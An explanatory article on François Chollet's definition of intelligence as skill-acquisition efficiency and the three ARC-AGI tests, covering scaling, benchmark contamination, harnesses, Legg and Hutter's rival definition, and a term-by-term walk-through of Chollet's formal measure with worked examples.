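# Intelligence as Skill-Acquisition Efficiency and the ARC Tests

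## Scaling, benchmarks and the three ARC tests in outline

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now usually ARC-AGI) is a series of three tests for artificial intelligence. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning machine intelligence about as broad as a person's. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, released the first test in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or roughly how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. The tests consist of puzzles and, more recently, small games. Ordinary people can solve them without training, and each has a rule that the solver should not have seen before.

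From 2019 to 2024, language models grew much larger and improved at almost everything researchers measured, yet they did very badly on the first ARC test. People who doubted that size alone would produce general intelligence emphasized this as evidence for their view. Scores on all three tests have since risen a long way, and people now disagree about what the gains mean.

### Language models and the scaling hypothesis

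A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word (or fragment of a word) that could come next. Repeatedly picking a word, adding it to the text and running the program again produces whole paragraphs. The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the latest predictions. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion.

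Guessing the next word well takes many skills, though it sounds like a narrow one. To guess the last line of a worked arithmetic problem reliably, for example, a program more or less has to get the arithmetic right.

Nearly all of these models use a single network design, the Transformer, introduced in 2017. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third ARC test, says that test scores then kept rising through more training data and computation, with no further change of design. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured part of this effect in 2020, finding that a model's prediction error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters, data or computation cuts the error by about the same fraction, as long as the other two don't run short. A company could therefore estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it.

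The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models trained on more data with more computation will reach general intelligence without fundamentally new ideas. The power law alone can't establish that, because it concerns errors in predicting text, and a lower error doesn't show whether a model can do a chemist's job. People mostly used benchmarks to connect lower error to abilities of that kind.

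A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare AI systems with one another and with earlier versions. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each generation of models tended to beat the smaller one before it in many subjects at once. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, lists MMLU, the much harder Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematical olympiads among the places where scaling brought breakthroughs. For advocates of scaling this was very strong evidence, because the same method, applied at larger and larger sizes, kept raising scores on tests that other people had designed. Chollet had objected, before most of these gains, that a high score can reflect what a system has stored as easily as how well it learns.

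### Computation before and after the question arrives

For years, "more computation" meant more pretraining. Once training ended, the parameters stayed fixed, and the model did about the same amount of computation for each word of its answer, whether the question was trivial or very hard.

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A crude way to use it is to have the model answer the same question a hundred times and keep the most common answer. Researchers introduced a better way in 2022, called chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its conclusion. Every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so a long chain gives the network extra rounds of calculation and a place to keep partial results.

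A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent one. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) put these systems "on par with the invention of" language models. With reasoning models, a score also depends on spending, because a developer can often gain a few more points by paying for longer reasoning. The foundation therefore now publishes the cost of a run beside the result.

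The implications for the scaling hypothesis are unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* calls test-time compute a second scaling paradigm, and an advocate of the hypothesis could accept that, since test-time compute is still more computation. But training models to reason at length was also a change of method, and Vahdati and colleagues take the shift as support for Chollet's view that larger models would never be enough. The judgment depends largely on what one would have counted as a "fundamentally new idea" before seeing the results.

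### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists since Raymond Cattell in the 1940s have distinguished between crystallized and fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge and practised skills, such as a large vocabulary. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out the rules of a strange card game by watching a few hands.

The ARC tests are meant to measure fluid intelligence. *ARC-AGI Series*, the ARC Prize foundation's own account of their design, gives written English as an example of what to leave out, because it would disadvantage people who don't read English and systems that weren't trained on large amounts of English text. So the puzzles assume only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, agents, number and geometry that some developmental psychologists think infants have.

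However, whether a problem calls for fluid or crystallized intelligence depends on who is solving it. A beginner has to reason through a chess endgame that a grandmaster remembers. Similarly, a puzzle can stop testing fluid intelligence for a solver who has practised on enough puzzles like it.

### Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation

Chollet worked at Google when he wrote the 2019 paper and was already known among programmers for creating Keras, a popular open-source library for building neural networks. He ran the first public contest on the puzzles in 2020. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes. According to The Decoder's article *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet's stated goal was to steer the field back towards general intelligence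 and away from language models that in his view mostly memorize patterns.

The competition grew into the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit whose president is Greg Kamradt. The foundation builds the tests and publishes part of them. It also runs new commercial models on the tests, posts verified scores, and pays prizes for open-source solutions. Outsiders can post their own results on a second leaderboard, but the foundation generally does not check them. According to the foundation's own history, ARC Prize scores now appear on the model cards (the documents that accompany a new model) of all four companies it calls the frontier labs.

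The ARC Prize foundation has taken a position on scaling. In *A North Star for AGI*, it says it believes that general intelligence "requires more than just scaling up existing AI models". When it launched the second test, ARC Prize (2025) said the puzzles highlight gaps that do not close by themselves as models grow. Chollet and Knoop also have their own AI research company, Ndea, and the foundation accepts donations from AI labs. Its testing policy offers some protection against bias. ARC Prize discloses its donors, bars staff with a personal interest in a lab from decisions about that lab's results, and has three outside academics review its methods, though not each individual score. These rules seem sensible, and anyone can try the published puzzles. Still, much of the most detailed writing on what ARC scores mean comes from ARC Prize itself, which has a stated view on the question.

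The foundation defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Some people instead define it as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which the foundation rejects as a measure of intelligence. A model could plausibly automate most of that work without learning as efficiently as humans, so people who use different definitions can agree on every score and still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved.

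### The three tests

| Test | Year | Format | What the solver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Still puzzles on grids of coloured cells | Study a few pairs of grids, find the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | The same, with harder puzzles | The same, where rules run over several steps, interact or depend on context |
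| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Turn-based games on a larger grid, without instructions | Discover by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win in few actions |

The main change comes between the second test and the third. A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, to be interpreted, while in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to seek out information, and each attempt uses up an action. (The foundation showed a preview of six games in July 2025, so some authors date the test to then; the full version came out in March 2026.) With ARC-AGI-2 nearly exhausted and one model at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under one of its two test set-ups, the foundation is preparing an ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

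### Hidden questions and the software around a model

Companies train language models on text collected in bulk, much of it from the internet. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they may well end up in the training data, and a model can then score highly by recall. Contamination is a rise in score caused by having the test items, or material closely like them, in the training data. The ARC tests try to limit contamination by dividing their items into sets and showing each set to different people.

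The public set is open to everyone for practice and development. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, so testers must send them the questions over the internet. The foundation requires the companies to agree not to keep this data, but concedes that some may still leak over time. The foundation shares the private set with only a few trusted parties and uses it for the prize competition, where entrants submit a complete program that runs offline. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 private games.

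The offline rule excludes the largest commercial models from the competition, because their owners don't release them. Competition entries also run with limited computing power. A prize-winning score and a famous model's score on nominally the same test therefore usually come from different questions and very different amounts of hardware, so comparing them directly is risky.

The foundation also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Models should do better on questions they may have seen, so a shrinking gap may mean that the hidden questions have started to leak. This check is reasonable only if the relative difficulty of the two sets is known, and that has been hard to establish. For ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the public evaluation puzzles seemed easier than the private ones and that nobody knew exactly why. Contamination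 and the small number of puzzles were both possible explanations. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's documents contradict each other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as the easier ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes or reasoning and carries out its actions. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs a harness to play a game. The harness also determines how much of the earlier play the model sees, which can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarized old material when space ran out. The official harness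 had discarded the reasoning after every move. With the new harness, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI gave its model extra help there or removed a handicap. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a harness without that memory arguably makes the comparison with them unfair. But a harness can also include strategies that a programmer worked out in advance, and then part of the score reflects the programmer's work.

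Any rise in an ARC score leaves the same uncertainty about whether the system has become better at learning or its developers have given it more help. Suppose a system solves a fifth of the puzzles one year and four fifths the next. It may now learn more from the same few examples, which is what Chollet meant by intelligence. But its developers may have trained it on a million similar puzzles, used a hundred times more computation on each question, or written a better harness. ARC Prize warns that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data developers can "buy" levels of skill, and a leaderboard doesn't distinguish points gained this way from any others.

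## The 2019 argument that skill does not measure intelligence

Chollet (2019) warned that developers can "buy" skill. A system may perform extremely well at the task its developers intended and still fail almost completely at one they did not prepare it for.

In steps, the informal argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system's performance at a task depends on its priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with), its experience (the relevant information it receives while learning) and its ability to turn these into skill in new situations.
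2. Developers who know the task in advance can keep adding priors or experience until performance is as high as they like.
3. So a high score at such a task is compatible with very little ability to handle new situations.
4. Intelligence is the ability to turn priors and experience into new skill.
5. Therefore a high score at a task known in advance does not measure intelligence, and a proper measure has to take priors and experience into account.

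Chollet's extreme case is a hash table, a simple structure that stores answers and looks them up. If someone stored enough game positions with a good move for each, a program could play well by finding the stored position closest to the current one, but it would have learned nothing that helps with any other game.

OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2, is a less extreme case. It needed about 45,000 years' worth of play. Lacker points out in *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* that professional players spend a few years on the game. People could beat the program after a few days of practice against it.

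The claim that developers can produce as much skill as they like is clearly right for board games and video games, where a computer can generate practice almost for free. It is less obvious for running a company, where data is scarce and situations rarely repeat. The conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes make it, because high skill at a task the developers did not foresee would still be good evidence of intelligence, and the ARC tests depend on that.

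### Chess and the "AI effect"

Some early AI researchers expected that a program would need a wide range of mental abilities to play chess well, because people do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by searching through enormous numbers of positions, aided by chess knowledge from its engineers. Its main search method is very useful for chess but, as Lacker notes, not much use for anything that isn't like chess.

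Why, then, does it seem reasonable to call a human grandmaster intelligent? Nobody is born knowing chess. A person who becomes very good at it must have learned from a limited number of games, using the same memory, planning and capacity to learn from mistakes that they use for everything else. We know roughly how people come by the skill, so we can infer the general abilities behind it. With Deep Blue we also know how the skill came about, and the inference fails. (A pocket calculator is a cheaper example. Someone who multiplies six-digit numbers in their head is probably clever, and nobody thinks that about the calculator.)

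Chollet uses this to explain the "AI effect", in which a machine does something people thought required intelligence and critics then deny that it did. AI researchers often complain that the critics keep changing the standard. Chollet thinks the critics are mostly right about the machine. They had assumed that the task required general ability because a person would need it, and then learned that a machine could do it without that ability. In the case of chess, the intelligence was in the engineers' work of figuring out how to make a machine play, and the program is the product of that work. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, a sympathetic summary by Lange, calls skills an "artifact" of an intelligent system.

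That seems right about chess. But critics could use the same explanation to dismiss any success, unless they say beforehand which one would change their minds. ARC was an attempt to name such a success in advance, though its own critics have since accused it of changing its target too.

### How far a system generalizes

To generalize is to handle situations that differ from those one has already met. Chollet distinguishes four levels.

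| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that its developers fully worked out | A noughts-and-crosses program that goes through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task that resemble the training cases | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen |
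| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A person learning an occupation that didn't exist when they were born |

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced local generalization and therefore needed training examples that covered the task densely. He left open the possibility that it would later generalize more strongly.

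The levels are hard to apply without specifying who a situation is new to. Suppose a delivery robot gets through a revolving door the first time it meets one, because an engineer thought of revolving doors and wrote a routine for them. The door was new to the robot but not to the engineer. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization, and he thinks it is a weak sign of intelligence because the engineer did the adapting. He wants to measure developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met before.

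Most machine learning tests measure only system-centric generalization. Researchers usually collect a large set of examples, train a system on most of them and test it on the rest. The test examples are new to the system, but its developers know exactly what kind to expect and can design for it. A test of developer-aware generalization must also contain tasks that the developers did not anticipate. This is hard to do in a public benchmark with a fixed format, because anyone who has seen a few hundred ARC puzzles can guess fairly well what the hidden ones will involve.

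### Neither a bag of skills nor a blank slate

Chollet thinks AI research inherited its measurement habits from two older views of the mind. In one, the mind is a collection of evolved, special-purpose skills. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined the field in a way that fits this view, as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. If this view were correct, researchers could measure progress by listing the tasks and checking off the ones machines can do.

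In the other view, the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. People usually cite the philosopher John Locke for this view, and Alan Turing compared a child's mind to a notebook with many blank sheets. A neural network that begins with random parameters closely resembles that notebook. People who hold this view pay little attention to what a system knew at the start, and they tend to ignore how much training data it used.

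Chollet concludes that the mind has both innate knowledge and a broad ability to learn. He argues that it is not just a collection of evolved skills, because people learn to do things evolution could not have prepared them for, such as driving. He also argues that it is not a blank slate, because infants seem to start with some knowledge of objects, number and so on, which makes later learning much faster. Comparing two learners fairly therefore requires knowing what each of them started with.

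### General relative to what?

Chollet holds that even a system with broad ability is general only relative to some scope, meaning a range of tasks, and that the human range is a small part of what is possible. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 for search and optimization methods. Any two methods, including random guessing, do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method does better on some problems only by doing worse on others, so when it works well, it does so because it suits the problems it is used on.

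He also compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fitness is real, and it is general in the sense that people who do well at one sport tend to do fairly well at others. In Lacker's version, LeBron James would beat an ordinary person at juggling after a day's practice each. But if fitness were tested at an average location in the solar system, every human would score zero. The mind has similar gaps. People have good instincts for two- and three-dimensional geometry and almost none for four. They are also quite good at spotting a short route through a set of points but terrible at spotting the longest one, though the two tasks are similar for a computer.

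Human limits are easy to miss because we judge performance by human standards. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is not good at chess compared with an ordinary modern chess program. They accept nearly all of Chollet's emphasis on learning but think he should drop the word "general", since he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

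Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had made a similar claim in public in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he called brains "extremely general" because in theory an architecture like theirs can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Chollet could accept this without weakening his argument much, because his definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, and a system that would eventually learn anything might still learn most things very slowly.

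### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known rival definition is meant to work without a human scope. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and, in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

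An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment receives the actions and sends back observations and rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Chess fits this scheme, and so does a maze or a coin-guessing game. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour (or whose probabilities, if chance plays a part) a computer could calculate, on the condition that the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

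$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of allowed environments. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

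The formula needs weights because giving equal weight to infinitely many environments would not produce a sensible total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under this rule, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the weighted formula.

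Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude agent that records which actions led to reward and mostly repeats them would score higher. Legg and Hutter therefore agree with Chollet that skill at chess alone is very little evidence of intelligence. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

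Unlike Chollet, Legg and Hutter avoid using humans as the reference point for measuring intelligence. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Legg and Hutter want an absolute scale because machines could differ from one another by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines keeps changing. They also want the scale to work for dogs, flies and robots, which have different senses and circumstances. And a human intelligence test is designed for people, who aren't collections of algorithms written for IQ questions, but the same can't be assumed of a computer. It is unclear whether humans would do especially well on Legg and Hutter's scale, because so much of the brain is devoted to processing input from human senses.

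No program can calculate $K$ in general, so no one can compute an agent's score. Legg and Hutter present the formula as an ideal for practical tests to approximate.

Chollet replies that the human frame of reference is necessary. We can recognize and measure a system's intelligence only over a range of tasks that we share with it, and human intelligence, our only example of broad intelligence, is specialized. He concludes that AI research should aim at human-like intelligence and "benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence".

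Chollet's no-free-lunch argument does not refute Legg and Hutter's formula. The theorem gives every possible problem the same weight, and Legg and Hutter point out that they don't. But choosing weights is also a way of choosing a scope, and their choice is less neutral than it looks because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (strictly, on the "reference machine" that runs the program). In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue would move up the ranking. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, but admit that they have no elegant solution. This gives Chollet a decent case that everyone has to choose a scope, but it doesn't follow that the human one is best. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that he gains precision by making the definition anthropocentric.

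The two definitions differ less over efficiency than they appear to. Legg and Hutter exclude efficiency from intelligence, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns efficient use of hardware, whereas Chollet's informal argument concerns knowledge and data. Legg and Hutter's formula already favours agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners miss out on reward, but it does not penalise built-in knowledge. When critics raise the case of a gigantic table of precomputed answers, Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent succeeds, as long as it does so across a huge range of environments. For Chollet, such a table is the standard example of a system with plenty of skill and no intelligence.

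### Is the definition just a stipulation?

No one has to accept that intelligence is the ability to turn priors and experience into new skill. Many people care what a system can do but not how it learned to do it. For example, a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has no particular reason to ask how many cases the system trained on.

Some academics define general intelligence in a similar way. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models do have it. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they look for competence across many domains and strong performance within each, and point out that no individual human can do everything either. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. This is close to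 Chollet's point that enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce skill without intelligence.

The ordinary use of the word "intelligence" doesn't settle the question. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn new things faster, but the adult makes far fewer mistakes, and most people are somewhat inclined towards both answers. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) found the same difficulty with a related definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who equates intelligence with adapting when knowledge and resources are insufficient. They agreed with much of it but thought it risked excluding some systems that we would call intelligent, including what they call "Resilient Experts", and they wanted success at tasks to count for a little more. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar compromise, that skill-acquisition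 efficiency is surely a manifestation of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word.

Chollet says he is offering a useful guide for research, not the one true definition of intelligence. His argument about priors and training data would hold even without the word "intelligence". Lacker, who says it doesn't bother him how anyone defines intelligence, still agrees that AI systems needed far more data than people to learn the same things. How a system acquired a skill also matters in practice whenever a job will produce situations that the training didn't cover. For example, it matters to a patient whose disease is new to a diagnostic system, though a patient with a common disease can ignore it.

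### Skill and efficiency may rise together

A more serious objection is that the definition, even if correct, may make little difference in practice. The most skilled systems may usually be the best learners too, in which case ordinary benchmarks would track intelligence well enough.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Legg and Hutter remark that we would expect good learners to know more, except those who have had little education. Knowledge is a fair guide to learning ability only among people who have had similar chances to acquire it. AI systems have not had similar chances, because their developers decide how much data each one gets and have strong commercial reasons to give it more of whatever raises the score.

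Still, there is evidence for the objection. A 2020 study of scaling by Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer training examples than smaller ones to reach the same prediction error. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper that year reported that larger models also gained more from a handful of worked examples in the prompt. If these findings hold, scaling improved some learning ability along with skill, so it is slightly unfair to describe the improvement as "bought".

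Learning ability is also hard to reduce to a single number. *On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000, so which one learned more efficiently depends on how many rounds are counted.

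The same problem affects the evidence from language models. A large model may learn a new task from five examples, but only after pretraining on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. The model is a quick learner if we count only what it sees after pretraining. Under Chollet's definition, whatever in the pretraining text is relevant to the new task also counts, either as experience or as priors.

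## The formal definition, term by term

Chollet measures priors and experience in bits so that they can be added. He uses the lengths of computer programs to measure what a learner knew at the start, what it could have learned from its data, and how far the simplest reading of that data falls short of a real solution. The formula needs only fractions and averages, but some of its consequences are easy to miss, including a limit on which numbers can appear in an example.

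### Information as program length

The algorithmic complexity of a string $s$, written $H(s)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $s$. This is the Kolmogorov complexity from Legg and Hutter's measure. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses has high complexity, because it almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Programs are also strings of bits, so they have algorithmic complexities too.

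The conditional form, $H(s_1|s_2)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input. For example, a dictionary in reverse alphabetical order is a very long string, but a short program can produce it from the ordinary dictionary by reversing the order of the entries. Having a telephone directory as input instead would hardly shorten the program. The difference $H(s_1) - H(s_1|s_2)$ therefore measures how much information $s_2$ contains about $s_1$.

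This measure does not include running time. A program that contains the rules of chess and tries every continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly and fit on a few pages. Perfect chess therefore contains very little information by this measure, even though the program would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

### The learner and the program it writes

Chollet calls the learner the intelligent system and what it produces a skill program. Only the learner can be intelligent in his sense. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks is an intelligent system, and the finished network, with its parameters frozen, is a skill program.

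Suppose the task is to sort parcels into bins. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The task produces a situation, here a parcel with a label.
2. The intelligent system writes a skill program, without having seen this label.
3. The skill program reads the label and gives a response, here a bin number.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback. The feedback may be the full score, a hint or nothing.
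5. The intelligent system updates itself using the situation, the response and the feedback.

The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is a curriculum. When it ends, the last skill program handles a new series of parcels without help from the system that wrote it. The program's skill is its average total score over all the series it could have received. The evaluator also picks a skill threshold, $\theta$, and any program that reaches it counts as a solution.

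The freezing serves only to define skill at one moment. Chollet warns against comparing the evaluation phase to a child sitting an IQ test. The child keeps learning during the test, so under the formalism the test would count as more training, with the feedback left blank.

### Generalization difficulty

Two programs matter for the next definition. $Sol$ is the shortest program that reaches the threshold $\theta$ at task $T$ during evaluation. $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that would have done as well as possible on the training situations in curriculum $C$. (Chollet labels nearly every symbol with its task, threshold and curriculum, but the formulas are easier to read with most of those labels left out.)

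These can be quite different. Suppose every training parcel is domestic, but the supervisor's feedback sometimes mentions where foreign parcels would go. The shortest program that sorts the training parcels perfectly leaves foreign parcels out, since a rule for them would add length and earn nothing. If foreign parcels then turn up in the evaluation, someone has to add the missing rules. Generalization difficulty measures how long the addition is, as a fraction of the whole solution:

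$$GD = \frac{H(Sol\,|\,TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet describes this as the fraction of the solution that the training program explains, but the formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. The formula is more reliable than the wording, because he then says the difficulty is zero when the training program already works in the evaluation.

The shortest program that fits the data can fail on new cases, although Occam's razor roughly recommends choosing it. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. But if −0.1 had been false, the shorter rule would have been right, so the example gives no general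 reason to prefer longer programs.

So far the definition ignores what the developers built in, such as rules for foreign parcels that an engineer had already installed. To measure developer-aware generalization, Chollet adds the initial state of the system, $IS_{t=0}$, to what comes for free:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(Sol\,|\,TrainSol,\,IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol)}$$

This developer-aware version is the one in his final formula.

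### Priors and experience

Priors are the fraction of the solution that the initial system already contains:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol\,|\,IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol)}$$

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts against a system. If a parcel sorter has an encyclopedia in its memory, the articles on medieval music barely lower its score, because they do not shorten the description of the solution.

Experience builds up one step at a time. At step $t$ the system is in state $IS_t$ and receives $data_t$, meaning the situation, the response and the feedback. The experience at that step is the amount by which the data could shorten what is still missing:

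$$E_t = H(Sol\,|\,IS_t) - H(Sol\,|\,IS_t,\,data_t)$$

The total for a curriculum is the sum over all steps, again as a fraction of the solution's length:

$$E = \frac{\sum_t E_t}{H(Sol)}$$

Experience in the formula measures the information available to the learner, whether or not the learner absorbed it. Noise adds nothing, and a repeated lesson counts again only if the learner missed it before. Generalization difficulty and priors always lie between 0 and 1, while experience can exceed 1 for a slow learner.

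The number of examples doesn't appear in the definition. One parcel with a detailed note from the supervisor can supply more experience than a thousand parcels marked only "right" or "wrong".

### The full expression

The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T \in scope}\left(\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C\,\frac{GD_{IS}}{P + E}\right)$$

The fraction inside the sum is generalization difficulty divided by priors plus experience. $P_C$ is the probability that the system goes through curriculum $C$ (the $P$ in the fraction stands for priors). The sum covers only $Cur_T$, the curricula that end with the system producing a solution. If a learner succeeds half the time, these probabilities add up to a half, and its score falls accordingly.

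The formula then multiplies the result by the threshold $\theta_T$ and by $\omega_T$, a weight for how much the evaluator values that level of skill at the task. $Avg$ averages over all the tasks in the scope. Chollet also gives a second version, which replaces the fixed threshold with the best skill the system could reach at the task.

### Two learners and a 100-bit solution

Suppose the shortest good parcel sorter is 100 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. Two learners each start with 20 of those bits, so $H(Sol|IS_{t=0})$ is 80 and their priors are 0.2. The curriculum has four lessons, each shown twice in a row and each containing 20 of the missing bits. The shortest program that fits the training parcels, together with what either learner started with, leaves 40 bits of the sorter unexplained, so generalization difficulty is 0.4.

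The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time, so it gets 20 bits of experience from each of the four lessons and none from the repeats, for a total of 80 bits. The slow learner absorbs each lesson only on the second showing. Every showing therefore contains 20 bits that it lacks, and the eight showings add up to 160 bits.

For simplicity, let $\omega_T \cdot \theta_T = 1$ and let this curriculum have probability 1. Every term is divided by the length of the solution, so that length cancels and the score can be computed directly in bits.

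| Learner | Unexplained bits | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Slow | 40 | 20 | 160 | 40/180 ≈ 0.22 |
| Fast, given 90 bits at the start | 5 | 90 | 10 | 5/100 = 0.05 |

In the last row, developers give the fast learner most of the solution. Only 10 bits are missing, so at most 10 can be unexplained, and the example assumes that the training program accounts for half of them. The learner sorts parcels as well as before, but its score falls to an eighth of what it was.

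The definitions don't allow the fast learner to have only 30 bits of experience. It ends up with all 100 bits of the solution, and it can't compute the missing 80, because algorithmic complexity already assumes unlimited computation. Apart from lucky guesses and a few bits of overhead, those bits have to come from the data. So for any learner that ends up with the shortest solution, priors and experience add up to at least 100 bits. The total can fall below 100 only if the learner finds a longer solution, because the formula still measures everything against the shortest one.

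As a result, the formula penalizes the fast learner's gift only through the numerator, where the developer-aware difficulty drops from 40 bits to 5. Although priors appear in the denominator, the fast learner's denominator is 100 bits with or without the gift, because each bit given at the start is one it no longer needs to learn. With the simpler version of generalization difficulty, which ignores the initial system, the gift would not have lowered the fast learner's score.

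The slow learner would score 5/110, or about 0.045, with the same head start. That is almost level with the fast learner, even though the slow one still needs to see everything twice. A task that developers have mostly solved in advance is therefore a poor test of which system learns better.

A pretrained language model somewhat resembles the learner in the last row. Chollet assumes for simplicity that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, so if the task begins when the model first sees a puzzle, everything in its parameters belongs to $IS_{t=0}$. Any task-relevant knowledge there raises the model's priors and lowers the developer-aware difficulty. Counting pretraining as experience instead would change both the numerator and the denominator, and people dispute which way of counting is right.

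### Computation, time, energy and risk

The formula concerns only efficiency with information. Chollet lists several other kinds that someone might care about:

- the computation needed to run the finished skill program
- the computation the intelligent system needs to produce it
- the time before the program is ready
- the energy spent on learning or on running the program
- the risk involved in gaining experience, as when an animal explores dangerous ground

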